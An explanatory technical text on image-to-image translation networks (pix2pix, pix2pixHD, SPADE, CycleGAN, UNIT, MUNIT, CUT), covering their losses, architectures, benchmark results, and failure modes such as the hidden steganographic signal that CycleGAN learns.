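Isola and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from cities in and near Germany in which people had labelled every pixel by class. They trained pix2pix to turn the label maps into photographs. They scored the results with a segmentation network that had been trained on real street scenes to label each pixel of a photograph. If a generated car looks enough like a car, the network should label it as one. The score is the share of pixels whose label from the network matches the original map.

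| Training loss | Per-pixel accuracy |
|---|---|
| L1 alone | 0.42 |
| Ordinary GAN, discriminator without the map | 0.22 |
| Conditional GAN | 0.57 |
| L1 + ordinary GAN | 0.64 |
| L1 + conditional GAN (pix2pix) | 0.66 |
| Real photographs | 0.80 |

The ordinary GAN did worst because its generator produced nearly the same street for every map, and its discriminator, which did not receive the map, could not detect the mismatch. Once the L1 term pulled the output toward the matching photograph, giving the discriminator the map raised the score only from 0.64 to 0.66. Most of the improvement over L1 alone came from adding a discriminator, with or without the map.

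The researchers then varied the patch size and kept the rest of the objective fixed.

| Patch width in pixels | Per-pixel accuracy | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | More colourful than L1 alone, equally blurry |
| 16 | 0.65 | Sharp, with repeating tiles |
| 70 | 0.66 | Sharp, with less tiling |
| 286 (whole picture) | 0.42 | No visible improvement over 70 |

A one-pixel discriminator can detect only that the colours are too dull, which was enough to turn the grey bus red. A discriminator that sees 16-pixel patches can also detect blur, but not texture that repeats from one patch to the next. The poor result for the whole-picture discriminator is harder to explain. Isola and colleagues suggested that its extra layers and weights made it harder to train. If so, the result is not evidence that judging a larger area is harmful in itself.

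Kumar and colleagues also got their best results with 70-pixel patches on street scenes, maps and building fronts. Their FID on Cityscapes was 100.5 at 70 pixels, 147.5 at 16 and 154.2 at 286. The original accuracy scores for the 16-pixel and 70-pixel patches, by contrast, were almost equal. FID compares the statistics of whole images, so tiling may worsen the score even when it does not stop a segmentation network from recognising a road.

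In the opposite direction, from photograph to label map, adding the discriminator made the results worse. The generator trained with L1 alone labelled 86% of pixels correctly, and the one trained with the full pix2pix objective labelled 83%. A photograph leaves little doubt about which pixels are road, so L1 has few alternatives to blur together and the adversarial term can improve little.

### The test on crowd workers

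A segmentation network can recognise a generated car that would not fool a person. So Isola and colleagues also recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each trial, a worker viewed one real and one fake picture for a second each and then had unlimited time to choose the fake. The first ten trials were practice, with feedback on each answer, and the next 40 counted. About 50 workers tested each method, and nobody took part twice.

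The 18.9% result for aerial photographs given earlier, against 0.8% for L1 alone, comes from this test. The researchers deliberately used real and fake photographs of different places, because a worker who could compare two versions of the same block would have found almost every fake. Workers also saw each picture for only one second, which made fakes harder to spot. The test therefore measured whether a picture passes at a glance, and workers still identified about four fakes in five.

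In the reverse task, making maps from aerial photographs, the full objective fooled workers in 6.1% of trials and L1 alone in 2.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Isola and colleagues suggested that people notice small structural errors more easily in a map, with its straight lines and flat colours, than in the irregular texture of an aerial photograph. For colouring black-and-white photographs, pix2pix fooled workers in 22.5% of trials, compared with 27.8% for a system that other researchers had designed specifically for colouring.

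### Higher resolution with pix2pixHD

Pix2pix produced pictures 256 pixels wide. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017) applied it directly to larger pictures in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs*, but training became unstable and the results were poor. In a picture 2,048 pixels wide, a 70-pixel patch covers only 3% of the width, so the discriminator can check little more than texture. Their system, pix2pixHD, changed the generator, the discriminator and the loss.

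The developers built the generator in two parts. The first network is trained alone to make a picture of 1,024 by 512 pixels. A second network is then wrapped around it, which takes the label map as input at 2,048 by 1,024 pixels and adds the first network's last feature maps to its own. After the second network has been trained, both are trained together. The first network generates the overall scene at a size where training is stable, so the second mostly has to add detail.

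Three discriminators of the same design then score the picture, one at full size, one at half size and one at quarter size. A 70-pixel patch of the quarter-size picture covers 280 pixels of the original, while the patches of the full-size picture still reveal missing detail. Wang and colleagues often found repeated patterns in the output when they used a single discriminator. In a paired comparison, 69.2% of participants preferred the pictures made with three. But even 280 pixels is less than a seventh of the picture's width, so two distant parts of a scene can still be inconsistent without affecting any score.

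The new loss term, feature matching, does much of the work that L1 did in pix2pix. Let D⁽ⁱ⁾ be the output of layer i of a discriminator and Nᵢ the number of values in it. For each discriminator, the term is

L_FM = E[Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) ‖D⁽ⁱ⁾(x, y) − D⁽ⁱ⁾(x, G(x))‖₁],

and Wang and colleagues gave it a weight of 10. Pixel-by-pixel L1 penalises a generated leaf for lying three pixels from the real one. The later layers of a discriminator respond to patterns such as "leafy texture here", which the misplaced leaf can match. Only the generator trains on this term. The discriminator supplies the features and does not try to change the distance between them.

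An optional perceptual loss makes the same comparison using features from VGG, a network trained to classify photographs. Participants preferred images from the model trained with the full objective to those from the model trained with the adversarial loss alone in 68.6% of comparisons, and to those from the model trained without the perceptual loss in 58.9%.

Workers with unlimited time preferred pix2pixHD's images to pix2pix's in 93.8% of 5,000 comparisons on Cityscapes. Both images in each comparison were fakes, so this does not measure how often pix2pixHD's images would pass for photographs. A segmentation network labelled 83.8% of the pixels in pix2pixHD's images correctly, against 84.3% for real photographs. But when Wang and colleagues showed the fakes paired with real photographs for between an eighth of a second and eight seconds, the differences became easier to notice as the viewing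 time increased.

Pix2pixHD also made the output easier to control. An ordinary label map merges a row of parked cars into one block, so the researchers added a map of the boundaries between objects. They also trained an encoder to describe each object's appearance in the real photograph with three numbers, which the generator received as extra input. Unlike random noise, these numbers help predict the correct photograph, so the generator lowers its loss by using them. After training, a user can choose among ten typical settings for each object to, for example, repaint a car or change a road from asphalt to cobblestones.

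A user can edit a real photograph with such a system by first running segmentation software on it to get a label map. The user then changes the map, for example by relabelling trees as buildings, and the generator turns the edited map back into a photograph. Wang and colleagues did something similar with labelled parts of faces, changing skin colour and adding beards.

### SPADE and GauGAN

Park, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *Semantic Image Synthesis with Spatially-Adaptive Normalization* that pix2pixHD could lose information from its label map. When they gave it two maps, each filled entirely with a different label, it produced identical pictures.

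The cause was normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a convenient range. For each feature map, the software subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a convolutional layer turns a label map that is all sky into a grid of 3s and one that is all grass into a grid of 7s. Subtracting the mean turns both into grids of zeros, so later layers cannot tell sky from grass. Most real label maps contain several labels and lose less information, but they still lose some because they consist of large uniform regions.

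Park and colleagues replaced the step with spatially-adaptive normalization, or SPADE. It normalizes a value h as before and then calculates

γ(m) · (h − μ)/σ + β(m).

A small convolutional network computes the scale γ and the shift β for every position from the label map m. If β is −1 for sky and 2 for grass, the two grids of zeros become different again. The generator applies the scale and shift at every size from coarse to fine, so it no longer needs an encoder to process the map. It can start from random numbers, or from a code that describes the style of another photograph, such as its sunset colours. The public demonstration, GauGAN, turned people's rough painted layouts into landscape photographs.

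SPADE made the picture follow the layout more closely but did not raise the resolution. Park and colleagues trained on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels for COCO-Stuff and ADE20K, which are large collections of varied scenes, and 512 by 256 for Cityscapes. Both sizes are smaller than the output of pix2pixHD. To measure how well the pictures followed the layout, Park and colleagues used mean intersection over union. For each class, the area that the segmentation network and the original map both assign to it is divided by the area that either assigns to it, and the results are averaged over all classes.

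| Version | Weights (millions) | COCO-Stuff | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pix2pixHD | 183 | 14.6 | 20.3 | 58.3 |
| pix2pixHD with better training | 183 | 32.7 | 38.3 | 58.8 |
| The same, plus SPADE | 237 | 34.4 | 39.0 | 62.2 |
| SPADE generator without encoder | 96 | 35.2 | 38.5 | 62.3 |

On the two varied collections, most of the gain came from better training methods, such as limiting how strongly each layer can amplify its input. SPADE itself added a point or two on those collections and more than three on Cityscapes, and it allowed the generator to have about half as many weights. The perceptual loss mattered more than it had in pix2pixHD. Removing it lowered the COCO-Stuff score from 35.2 to 24.7.

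Crowd workers preferred SPADE to pix2pixHD in 86.6% of comparisons on COCO-Stuff but in only 53.6% on Cityscapes, where pix2pixHD already worked well. *Efficient Semantic Image Synthesis via Class-Adaptive Normalization* (2020) suggests that SPADE's benefit comes mainly from restoring the class of each region, and less from varying γ and β from pixel to pixel within a region.

### Where the pairs come from

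Pix2pix needs little training data. Isola and colleagues trained it to make building fronts from 400 labelled photographs, in under two hours on one graphics processor. The finished network translated a picture in well under a second, but it could only produce building fronts. So few pairs are enough partly because each one provides 65,536 pixels to compare and 900 patches to score. The software also enlarges each pair slightly, crops it at random and sometimes mirrors it, so the network rarely processes the same picture twice.

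Developers can often make the pairs automatically by doing the opposite of the edit they want. Software can remove the colour from any photograph or trace its edges, and pix2pix then learns to reverse that step. Park and colleagues collected 41,000 landscape photographs from the website Flickr and used a segmentation network to make the label maps instead of labelling the photographs by hand.

Other edits are hard to make in either direction. The L1 term requires the two pictures in a pair to line up. Isola and colleagues obtained day and night pairs from 91 fixed webcams, but photographs of a person taken ten years apart, or with a neutral face and then a smile, rarely show the same pose. No matching photographs exist for turning horses into zebras.

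## CycleGAN: learning an edit from two unmatched collections

Paired data is especially scarce for edits to faces. *Only a Matter of Style* (2021) calls photographs of one person taken over many years extremely challenging to collect, and *A3GAN* (2019) calls them prohibitively expensive. Photographs of one person that differ only in the person's sex do not exist.

Two separate collections of portraits are much easier to get than matched pairs. CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, has labels for features such as blond hair, eyeglasses and smiles. In *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017) sorted these photographs into faces with and without a given feature, then trained a translator on the two groups without needing the same person to appear in both.

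With unpaired data, there is no correct output for an L1 loss to compare against. A discriminator can still learn what zebras look like from unpaired zebra photographs, but this does not ensure that an output corresponds to its input. With three horse photographs and three zebra photographs, a generator could match horses to zebras one-to-one in six ways. Each would reproduce the real zebras perfectly, even if a horse facing left became a zebra facing right. Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training alone often led to mode collapse, where every input produces the same picture.

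CycleGAN adds a second generator that translates the image back. A sentence translated from English to French and back should match the original, and CycleGAN applies the same test to photographs.

### The full objective

CycleGAN trains four networks. The generator G turns pictures from collection X, such as horses, into pictures like those in collection Y, such as zebras. The generator F does the reverse. The discriminator D_Y learns to tell real zebras from G's output, and D_X learns to tell real horses from F's output. Unlike the discriminator in pix2pix, neither discriminator receives the generator's input picture, so neither can check whether the output matches it.

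Both adversarial losses use the least-squares form. The two generators together minimise

E[(D_Y(G(x)) − 1)²] + E[(D_X(F(y)) − 1)²] + 10 · L_cyc,

where the cycle-consistency loss is

L_cyc = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁].

Meanwhile, D_Y minimises

½ (E[(D_Y(y) − 1)²] + E[D_Y(G(x))²]),

and D_X minimises the matching expression for horses. The factor of ½ slows the discriminators' learning relative to the generators'.

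The cycle-consistency loss is the L1 distance between the restored photograph and the input, so each photograph serves as its own target. This also avoids much of the blur that L1 causes in pix2pix, where it pulls the output towards the median of many plausible photographs. CycleGAN applies L1 to the restored horse, which has only one correct answer, and leaves the look of the zebra to the discriminator. Zhu and colleagues also tried using an adversarial loss to compare the restored picture with the original, but it did not improve the results.

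### One horse photograph, there and back

Given a photograph of a brown horse standing in grass and facing left, G returns a striped version. If D_Y gives every patch a score of 0.4, the adversarial loss is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. F then converts the striped picture back into a brown horse. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the restored picture differs from the original by 0.06 on average, the cycle term adds 10 × 0.06 = 0.6.

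Backpropagation carries the restoration error through F into G, so both generators change. If G turned a left-facing horse to face right, nothing visible in the striped picture would indicate the original direction, and F's restored horse would be wrong in thousands of pixels. Leaving the pose and the grass alone makes the horse easier for F to restore, and it does not lower the score D_Y gives the image, because zebras also stand in grass.

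Coat colour is harder for F to restore, because a zebra is black and white whether the original horse was brown or grey. G can encode the horse's colour in faint patterns that F uses to recover it. This is one of several loopholes in the cycle-consistency loss.

The horse photograph also goes to D_X as a real example. In the same training step, F removes the stripes from a zebra photograph, D_X scores how much the result looks like a real horse photograph, and G puts the stripes back. Without this second cycle, F would learn to restore horses only from G's fakes, and only D_X would guide its edits to real zebras. After training, turning horses into zebras requires only G.

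### Architecture and training

Zhu and colleagues took the generator's design from earlier work on style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of an artwork.

| Stage | Layers | Grid for a 256-pixel picture | Feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One convolution, 7-by-7 filters | 256 × 256 | 64 |
| Shrinking | Two convolutions that move two pixels at a time | 64 × 64 | 256 |
| Translation | Nine residual blocks | 64 × 64 | 256 |
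| Enlarging | Two transposed convolutions | 256 × 256 | 64 |
| Output | One convolution, 7-by-7 filters | 256 × 256 | 3 |

Each residual block uses two convolutions with 3-by-3 filters to calculate a change, which it adds to its input. If the change is zero, the picture's features pass through untouched, so the design makes it easy to leave most of a scene as it was. Pictures 128 pixels wide need only six blocks. A transposed convolution does the opposite of a shrinking convolution, spreading each value over several positions of a grid twice as wide.

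The generator has no U-Net connections, and it needs them less than pix2pix's generator does because its smallest grid is much larger. That grid holds 64 × 64 × 256 values, about a million, which is five times as many as the photograph, compared with 512 in the smallest grid of pix2pix's U-Net.

Instance normalization, which normalizes each image separately, follows the convolutions. The discriminators are PatchGANs that score 70-by-70-pixel patches, as in pix2pix.

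Training starts from random weights and processes one picture from each collection at a time. It lasts 200 epochs, or passes through the data. The learning rate stays at 0.0002 for the first 100 epochs, then falls steadily to zero. To reduce oscillation, the software stores the 50 most recent fakes and trains the discriminators on these as well as on new ones. This keeps each discriminator trained on fakes from a few dozen steps ago, in case the generator starts producing similar ones again.

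The collections can be small. Zhu and colleagues used 939 photographs of horses and 1,177 of zebras. For Yosemite, they used 1,273 photographs taken in summer and 854 taken in winter.

### The identity loss

When Zhu and colleagues trained CycleGAN to turn Monet's paintings into photographs, it often turned daytime scenes into sunsets. The objective allows this because the photograph collection contains real sunsets, so the discriminator accepts generated ones, and F can learn to shift the colours back, so the cycle-consistency loss stays low.

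They therefore added a third term,

L_identity = E[‖G(y) − y‖₁] + E[‖F(x) − x‖₁],

with a weight of 5, half that of the cycle-consistency loss. Here G receives a real photograph, which is already in the target collection, and should return it unchanged. A generator that turns every blue sky orange would fail on daytime photographs. Once it has learned to keep their colours, it tends to keep those of the paintings too.

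The term suits edits that should preserve colour. Zhu and colleagues also used it to give smartphone pictures of flowers the kind of blurred background a professional camera produces. The term would be a poor fit for an edit that recolours most of the picture, such as turning a street map into an aerial photograph.

### How realistic and how accurate the results were

Zhu and colleagues used 25 people per method to repeat the crowd-worker test from the pix2pix work. CycleGAN's aerial photographs, made from street maps, fooled workers in 26.8% of trials, compared with 2.1% for the best of four other unpaired methods. Its maps, made from aerial photographs, fooled workers in 23.2% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the best of the other methods.

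These figures are not comparable with the 18.9% for pix2pix because the images and the workers differed. When the same researchers tested both systems on aerial photographs 512 pixels wide, training without pairs did not make the photographs look less real. CycleGAN fooled workers in 37.5% of trials and pix2pix in 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

Training without matched pairs did make the pictures less accurate. The workers judged only whether a picture looked real, not whether it matched its map. In per-pixel accuracy on Cityscapes, CycleGAN scored 0.52, compared with 0.71 for pix2pix and 0.40 for the best of the other unpaired methods. Realism may be enough for someone who wants a picture to pass as genuine, even if a building is in the wrong place.

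The researchers also removed parts of the objective and measured the share of correct pixels in both directions.

| Training loss | Label map to photograph | Photograph to label map |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle-consistency alone | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial alone | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Adversarial + cycle from label map | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial + cycle from photograph | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Full CycleGAN | 0.52 | 0.58 |
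| pix2pix, with paired data | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Cycle-consistency alone cannot teach the generators an edit, because two generators that change nothing restore every picture perfectly. Only the adversarial losses require G's output to look like a photograph.

The network trained with adversarial training alone had collapsed and returned the same label map for every photograph. It still scored surprisingly well because street scenes are so alike, with road below and buildings at the sides, that one fixed map gets about half the pixels right. Mean intersection over union, a stricter measure, better separates adversarial training alone, at 0.07, from the full system, at 0.16.

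Adversarial training plus only the cycle that starts from a label map scored 0.55 for making photographs, slightly above the full system's 0.52. This cycle directly rewards photographs from which F can recover the map, which may explain the higher score, though a gap of 0.03 could be chance. In the other direction, the one-cycle system collapsed to a single label map, as adversarial training alone did. Zhu and colleagues report that using only one cycle often made training unstable, especially for the direction without a cycle. The reason to use both cycles is therefore to keep both translators working, even if one scores slightly lower.

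### Why dogs do not become cats

CycleGAN changes colour and texture well but often fails to change shape. When Zhu and colleagues tried to use it to turn dogs into cats, it barely altered the pictures. They suspected that the failure came from the generator's design, which they had chosen for changes of appearance.

Gokaslan, Ramanujan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Shape Deformation in Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*, identified three causes. A patch discriminator cannot check whether a snout sits in the right place on a head. The generator's residual blocks all work at one grid size, which limits the changes it can learn. The pixel-by-pixel cycle loss favors keeping outlines in place, because F can paint over stripes more easily than it can rebuild an ear.

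Their system, GANimorph, changes all three. Its discriminator uses dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between filter weights to cover a larger area without extra weights. Its generator has residual blocks at several grid sizes. Its cycle loss is mostly a comparison of structure over areas of the picture, plus a lightly weighted L1 term.

To test it, they ran a segmentation network on cat pictures that each system had translated into dogs and measured the share of animal pixels labelled "dog".

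| System | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| GANimorph with a patch discriminator | 42.9% | 46.0% |
| GANimorph | 98.6% | 1.0% |

The discriminator explains only part of the difference between GANimorph and CycleGAN. Even with a patch discriminator, GANimorph changed far more than CycleGAN did, so its generator and losses must account for much of the difference. According to Gokaslan and colleagues, weighting the cycle loss too heavily prevents changes of shape, while weighting it too lightly lets the generator invent objects or collapse.

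The choice of test network affected the result. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, classified CycleGAN's translated pets as the new species even though people could see hardly any change. The generator had learned to make small alterations that mislead a classifier, so a high classifier score does not prove that an edit worked.

### Why riders get stripes

In another well-known failure, CycleGAN turned a horse into a zebra and put stripes on its rider too. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to their training photographs of wild horses and zebras, none of which showed a rider. The generator had no examples from which to learn to leave a rider unchanged. *Attention-GAN for Object Transfiguration in Wild Images* (2018) shows a similar case in which men's faces became black and white stripes.

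The architecture also contributes. *Unsupervised Attention-guided Image to Image Translation* (2018) points out that the generator has no explicit mechanism for choosing which parts of a scene to change, and adds an attention network for each generator to make that choice. *AttentionGAN* (2019) uses the generated picture only where its attention map marks the foreground and copies the rest from the input. In its example, a boy standing in front of a horse keeps his normal appearance.

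An attention network trained without labels can still select the wrong region. In the comparison from *Attention-GAN for Object Transfiguration in Wild Images*, the unlabelled version put stripes on the men's faces, as CycleGAN had. A version trained with outlines of the animals kept the background closest to the original. A faker who edits one photograph at a time has the simpler option of marking the region by hand.

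### UNIT: one code for both collections

Liu and colleagues published UNIT at about the same time as CycleGAN. They assumed that two matching pictures, such as the same street in sun and in rain, could both come from one internal code that records the scene without its weather. Each collection has its own encoder and generator. To make a sunny street rainy, the software encodes the picture with the sunny collection's encoder and feeds the resulting code to the rainy collection's generator.

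Nothing guarantees that a code represents the same content in both generators. UNIT encourages this with adversarial losses and weight sharing. Its two encoders share the weights of their last layers, which handle the most abstract features, and its two generators share the weights of their first layers.

Liu and colleagues tested the cycle constraint and shared weights, separately and together, on turning aerial photographs into maps, without using the matched pairs for training. They counted a pixel as correct if its colour was within 16 levels of the true map, and averaged the accuracy over five runs. Accuracy was 0.569 with the cycle constraint alone, which amounts to CycleGAN, 0.568 with shared weights alone, and 0.600 with both. Cycle consistency is therefore not the only way to tie outputs to inputs, and it complements weight sharing.

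A drawback of the shared code is that UNIT relies on the two collections having similar patterns, according to De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*.

### MUNIT: many outputs for one input

A winter photograph could match many summer ones, with different light and weather, but CycleGAN gives only one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*, proved that this follows from exact cycle consistency. Suppose a red shoe and a black shoe have the same outline drawing. F turns both into that drawing, so G receives the same input each time and cannot restore both shoes. Exact restoration is possible only if each drawing matches one photograph.

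MUNIT splits UNIT's code in two. A content code records the layout and is shared between the collections, while a style code records everything specific to one collection, such as the shoe's colour. To translate a picture, the software keeps its content code and adds a style code, either a random one from the target collection or one taken from an example photograph. Translating the picture back requires the original style code as well as the content code, so the software can recover both the red shoe and the black shoe.

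Huang and colleagues measured variety as the average difference between outputs from the same drawing, using features from an image classifier. On shoes, MUNIT scored 0.109 and CycleGAN scored 0.010. Feeding random noise into CycleGAN raised its score only to 0.016. Real shoes scored 0.293, so MUNIT covered only part of their variety. In paired comparisons, crowd workers preferred CycleGAN's shoes to MUNIT's 36% of the time.

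MUNIT translates between only two collections. StarGAN, a slightly earlier system, handles several with a single generator, which suits faces with many editable features.

### CUT: no way back

In *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation* (2020), Park, Efros and colleagues removed the second generator and its discriminator. Their method, CUT, replaces the requirement that the original horse be recoverable with a comparison of patches. Each patch of the zebra picture has to resemble the patch at the same position in the horse picture more than it resembles the horse picture's other patches. For example, the zebra's forehead should match the horse's forehead better than it matches a leg or the grass.

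The comparison uses features, not pixels. The first half of the generator encodes both pictures, and a small extra network turns each patch into a list of numbers of length 1. If v is the list for an output patch, v⁺ the one for the matching input patch and vₙ⁻ those for the others, the loss is

−log [exp(v·v⁺/0.07) / (exp(v·v⁺/0.07) + Σₙ exp(v·vₙ⁻/0.07))].

Each product measures how similar two lists are, with 1 meaning identical. If the similarity is 0.9 for the matching patch and 0.7 for each of three others, the fraction is 0.85 and the loss is 0.16. If all four are equally similar, the fraction is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. Dividing the similarities by 0.07 turns modest differences between them into large differences in loss.

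A brown horse and a white horse can now become the same zebra without penalty, because the encoder can ignore coat colour and compare body parts. CUT calculates the loss at five depths of the encoder, so it covers both fine detail and larger regions. It also applies the loss to images of real zebras passed through the generator, in place of the identity loss. This extra term made training more stable, though leaving it out improved the horse-to-zebra score.

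Park and colleagues compared the methods on the same graphics card. FastCUT is a lighter version without the extra term.

| Method | FID, horse to zebra | FID, cat to dog | Cityscapes pixel accuracy | Seconds per training step | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 77.2 | 85.9 | 55.9% | 0.40 | 4.81 |
| MUNIT | 133.8 | 104.4 | 56.5% | 0.39 | 3.84 |
| CUT | 45.5 | 76.2 | 68.8% | 0.24 | 3.33 |
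| FastCUT | 73.4 | 94.0 | 59.9% | 0.15 | 2.25 |

CUT beat CycleGAN on every measure, but it gained less on cats and dogs. This fits the explanation of the shape problem, since CUT kept CycleGAN's generator and patch discriminator. CUT also failed in some familiar ways, putting stripes on the background when a horse was in an unusual pose and giving one translated animal a tongue that wasn't in the original photograph.

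Later methods have improved on these scores. *CycleDiff* (2025) lists an FID of 52.1 on cats to dogs for a method called Santa. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) treats CycleGAN, UNIT and CUT as classical baselines with much less capacity than current diffusion models. Horse to zebra remains a standard test. *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026) uses it to compare a new method with CycleGAN and CycleGAN-Turbo, a diffusion-based successor.

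Engineers still use the original design. *Where the Cost Falls* (2026) calls it the dominant method for unpaired translation and tests four additions meant to stabilise it, including a gradient penalty and discriminators at several scales. Speed is one reason to keep it. *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* (2026), which compares methods for recolouring microscope images of tissue, notes that a trained CycleGAN translates an image in a single pass. The diffusion alternative, CycleDiffusion, needs 200 steps to turn the image into noise and another 200 to turn the noise into the new image.

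## What cycle consistency leaves open: ambiguous mappings, hidden signals and invented content

CycleGAN's main losses require the outputs to resemble the target collection and the second generator to be able to restore the inputs. Many different translations meet both requirements, including undesirable ones.

### Why many translations are equally good

In the earlier example of three horses and three zebras, all six one-to-one assignments passed the discriminator. Each also gives a cycle-consistency loss of zero if G makes that assignment and F reverses it. With n photographs in each collection, there are n! such assignments, which is 3,628,800 when n is ten.

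Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, extended this argument to continuous distributions. Let φ be a rearrangement of the horse pictures that leaves their distribution unchanged. Mirroring is one example, if horses face left as often as right. If G and F are a perfect solution, another one applies φ before G and undoes φ after F:

φ⁻¹(F(G(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x.

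The outputs still match the zebra collection because φ does not change the distribution of inputs. Moriakov and colleagues also proved the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such rearrangement. The cycle-consistency loss penalises a generator that mirrors only some horses, but a pair of generators that mirrors every picture in both directions has no extra loss.

To test whether real networks learn such rearrangements, the same researchers trained CycleGAN using one dataset of handwritten digits for both collections. Although the obvious solution was to leave every digit unchanged, the network tended to swap digits consistently, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s.

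They also mirrored the output of a CycleGAN trained on brain scans. Without an identity loss, mirroring raised the total loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, although the mirrored scans matched the correct ones far less well (15.4 decibels instead of 23.8, where higher is better). With an identity loss at a weight of 10, mirroring raised the total loss from 0.46 to 2.31. The identity loss therefore penalized mirroring much more heavily, but it made the unmirrored scans only slightly more accurate, at 24.6 decibels. The identity loss also helps less when the two collections look very different, because developers then have to give it a small weight.

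### What selects a sensible translation

In practice, CycleGAN usually leaves a horse facing the same way, so something besides the losses must favour that result. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) proposed in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* that the network's limited size does this. Scrambling the pairs takes extra computation, so a network just deep enough to produce convincing outputs may have too few layers to scramble them as well.

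They tested this with DiscoGAN, another translator with two generators, because CycleGAN's patch discriminator might have masked the effect of adding layers. They changed the generator's depth and measured how much each output face resembled the input face, using features from a face-recognition network. For turning men's faces into women's, they found:

| Layers | Mismatch with real women's faces | Similarity to the input face |
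|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.301 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.269 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.089 |

Four layers were too few to produce the new category reliably. Eight layers gave more realistic faces than six but lost most of the resemblance to the input. For changing blond hair to black, resemblance dropped sharply at ten layers instead of eight. Galanti and colleagues also removed the cycle-consistency loss. The outputs still clearly corresponded to the inputs for faces and for edge drawings of shoes, though not for turning handbags into shoes.

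Choosing the simplest mapping does not always resolve the ambiguity. In the researchers' smallest example, a network with two hidden units maps one line segment onto another. There are exactly two solutions, one that keeps the order of the points and one that reverses it, and they are equally simple.

CycleGAN also seems biased towards small changes. In *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation*, De Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019) tested it on two collections of pictures, one with 0s on the left and 1s on the right, and the other with the reverse. A translator could validly either change each digit in place or move it to the other side. CycleGAN changed the digit in place 99.9% of the time and never moved it. A developer who wanted the digits moved could not specify that through the training data. De Bézenac and colleagues got the digits to move 83.4% of the time by adding an explicit penalty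 for the kind of change they did not want.

In other cases, the translation CycleGAN learns appears to be a random choice among the possible ones, as Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) found in *Guiding the One-to-one Mapping in CycleGAN via Optimal Transport*.

A few matched pairs can remove much of the ambiguity. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single pair is enough if, among other conditions, each input value affects only a small and distinctive set of output values. In a test on rotating digits by 90 degrees, where unpaired methods often return a different digit, the paper's system had an average error of 0.20 with one pair, against 0.60 for CycleGAN and 0.81 for CUT. Turning edge drawings into rotated photographs of shoes took ten pairs, because real images meet the conditions only approximately. The ambiguity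 affects any method that only matches two distributions, including non-GAN methods such as flow matching, a relative of diffusion.

### The hidden signal in CycleGAN's maps

The cycle-consistency loss is supposed to make G preserve the visible content of its input. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that G can instead satisfy the loss by hiding information about the input in its output. Hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking picture is called steganography.

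They trained CycleGAN for 500 epochs on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. They then gave G a new photograph that included a white roof with a pattern of black dots. G's map showed the roof as solid grey, but F restored the dots precisely from that map. The same happened with nearly every photograph they tried. When they amplified the local contrast, they found fine variations in the apparently solid areas of the generated map that a real map did not have.

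Chu and colleagues tested where the information was by adding random noise to the generated maps and measuring how much the restored photographs changed, on average, across 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 had nearly the maximum effect. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, even though it affected the broad shapes that people see as the map. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, fine-grained signal.

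In another test, the researchers pasted a tree onto a field in two different places and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, F produced a photograph with both trees. Each change spread far beyond the tree's position. Adding one of these changes to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code depended on the rest of the picture.

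The training objective makes some such code necessary. Photographs that differ only in roof colours, trees and cars share one correct map, just as the red and black shoes shared an outline drawing. F can restore each photograph only if the maps differ somewhere, but the discriminator penalises visible differences from real maps. Faint variations satisfy both losses. A 256 × 256 colour map contains 196,608 values, so leaving each unchanged or raising it by one level could store 24,576 bytes, about the size of a small JPEG photograph.

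Chu and colleagues compared this to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a tiny change to a network's input to force a chosen output. They attacked F by starting from an arbitrary map and using gradient descent to adjust its pixels until F turned it into a chosen aerial photograph. The altered map looked the same as the original. The attack minimises ‖F(y) − x*‖ over the map y, where x* is the chosen photograph. CycleGAN's training minimises ‖F(G(x)) − x‖, so it amounts to training G to attack F. But F also changes during training and becomes easier to attack, so the alteration needed to produce a chosen photograph shrank as training went on.

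The survey *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites this result as a case of a system meeting its training objective without learning the intended task.

### Attempts to remove the signal

The simplest remedy is to damage the hidden signal during training. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, added noise to each translated picture before the second generator received it, so that a faint signal no longer helped it restore the original. As an alternative, they added a "guess" discriminator, which receives an original picture and its restored version in random order and learns to pick out the restored one.

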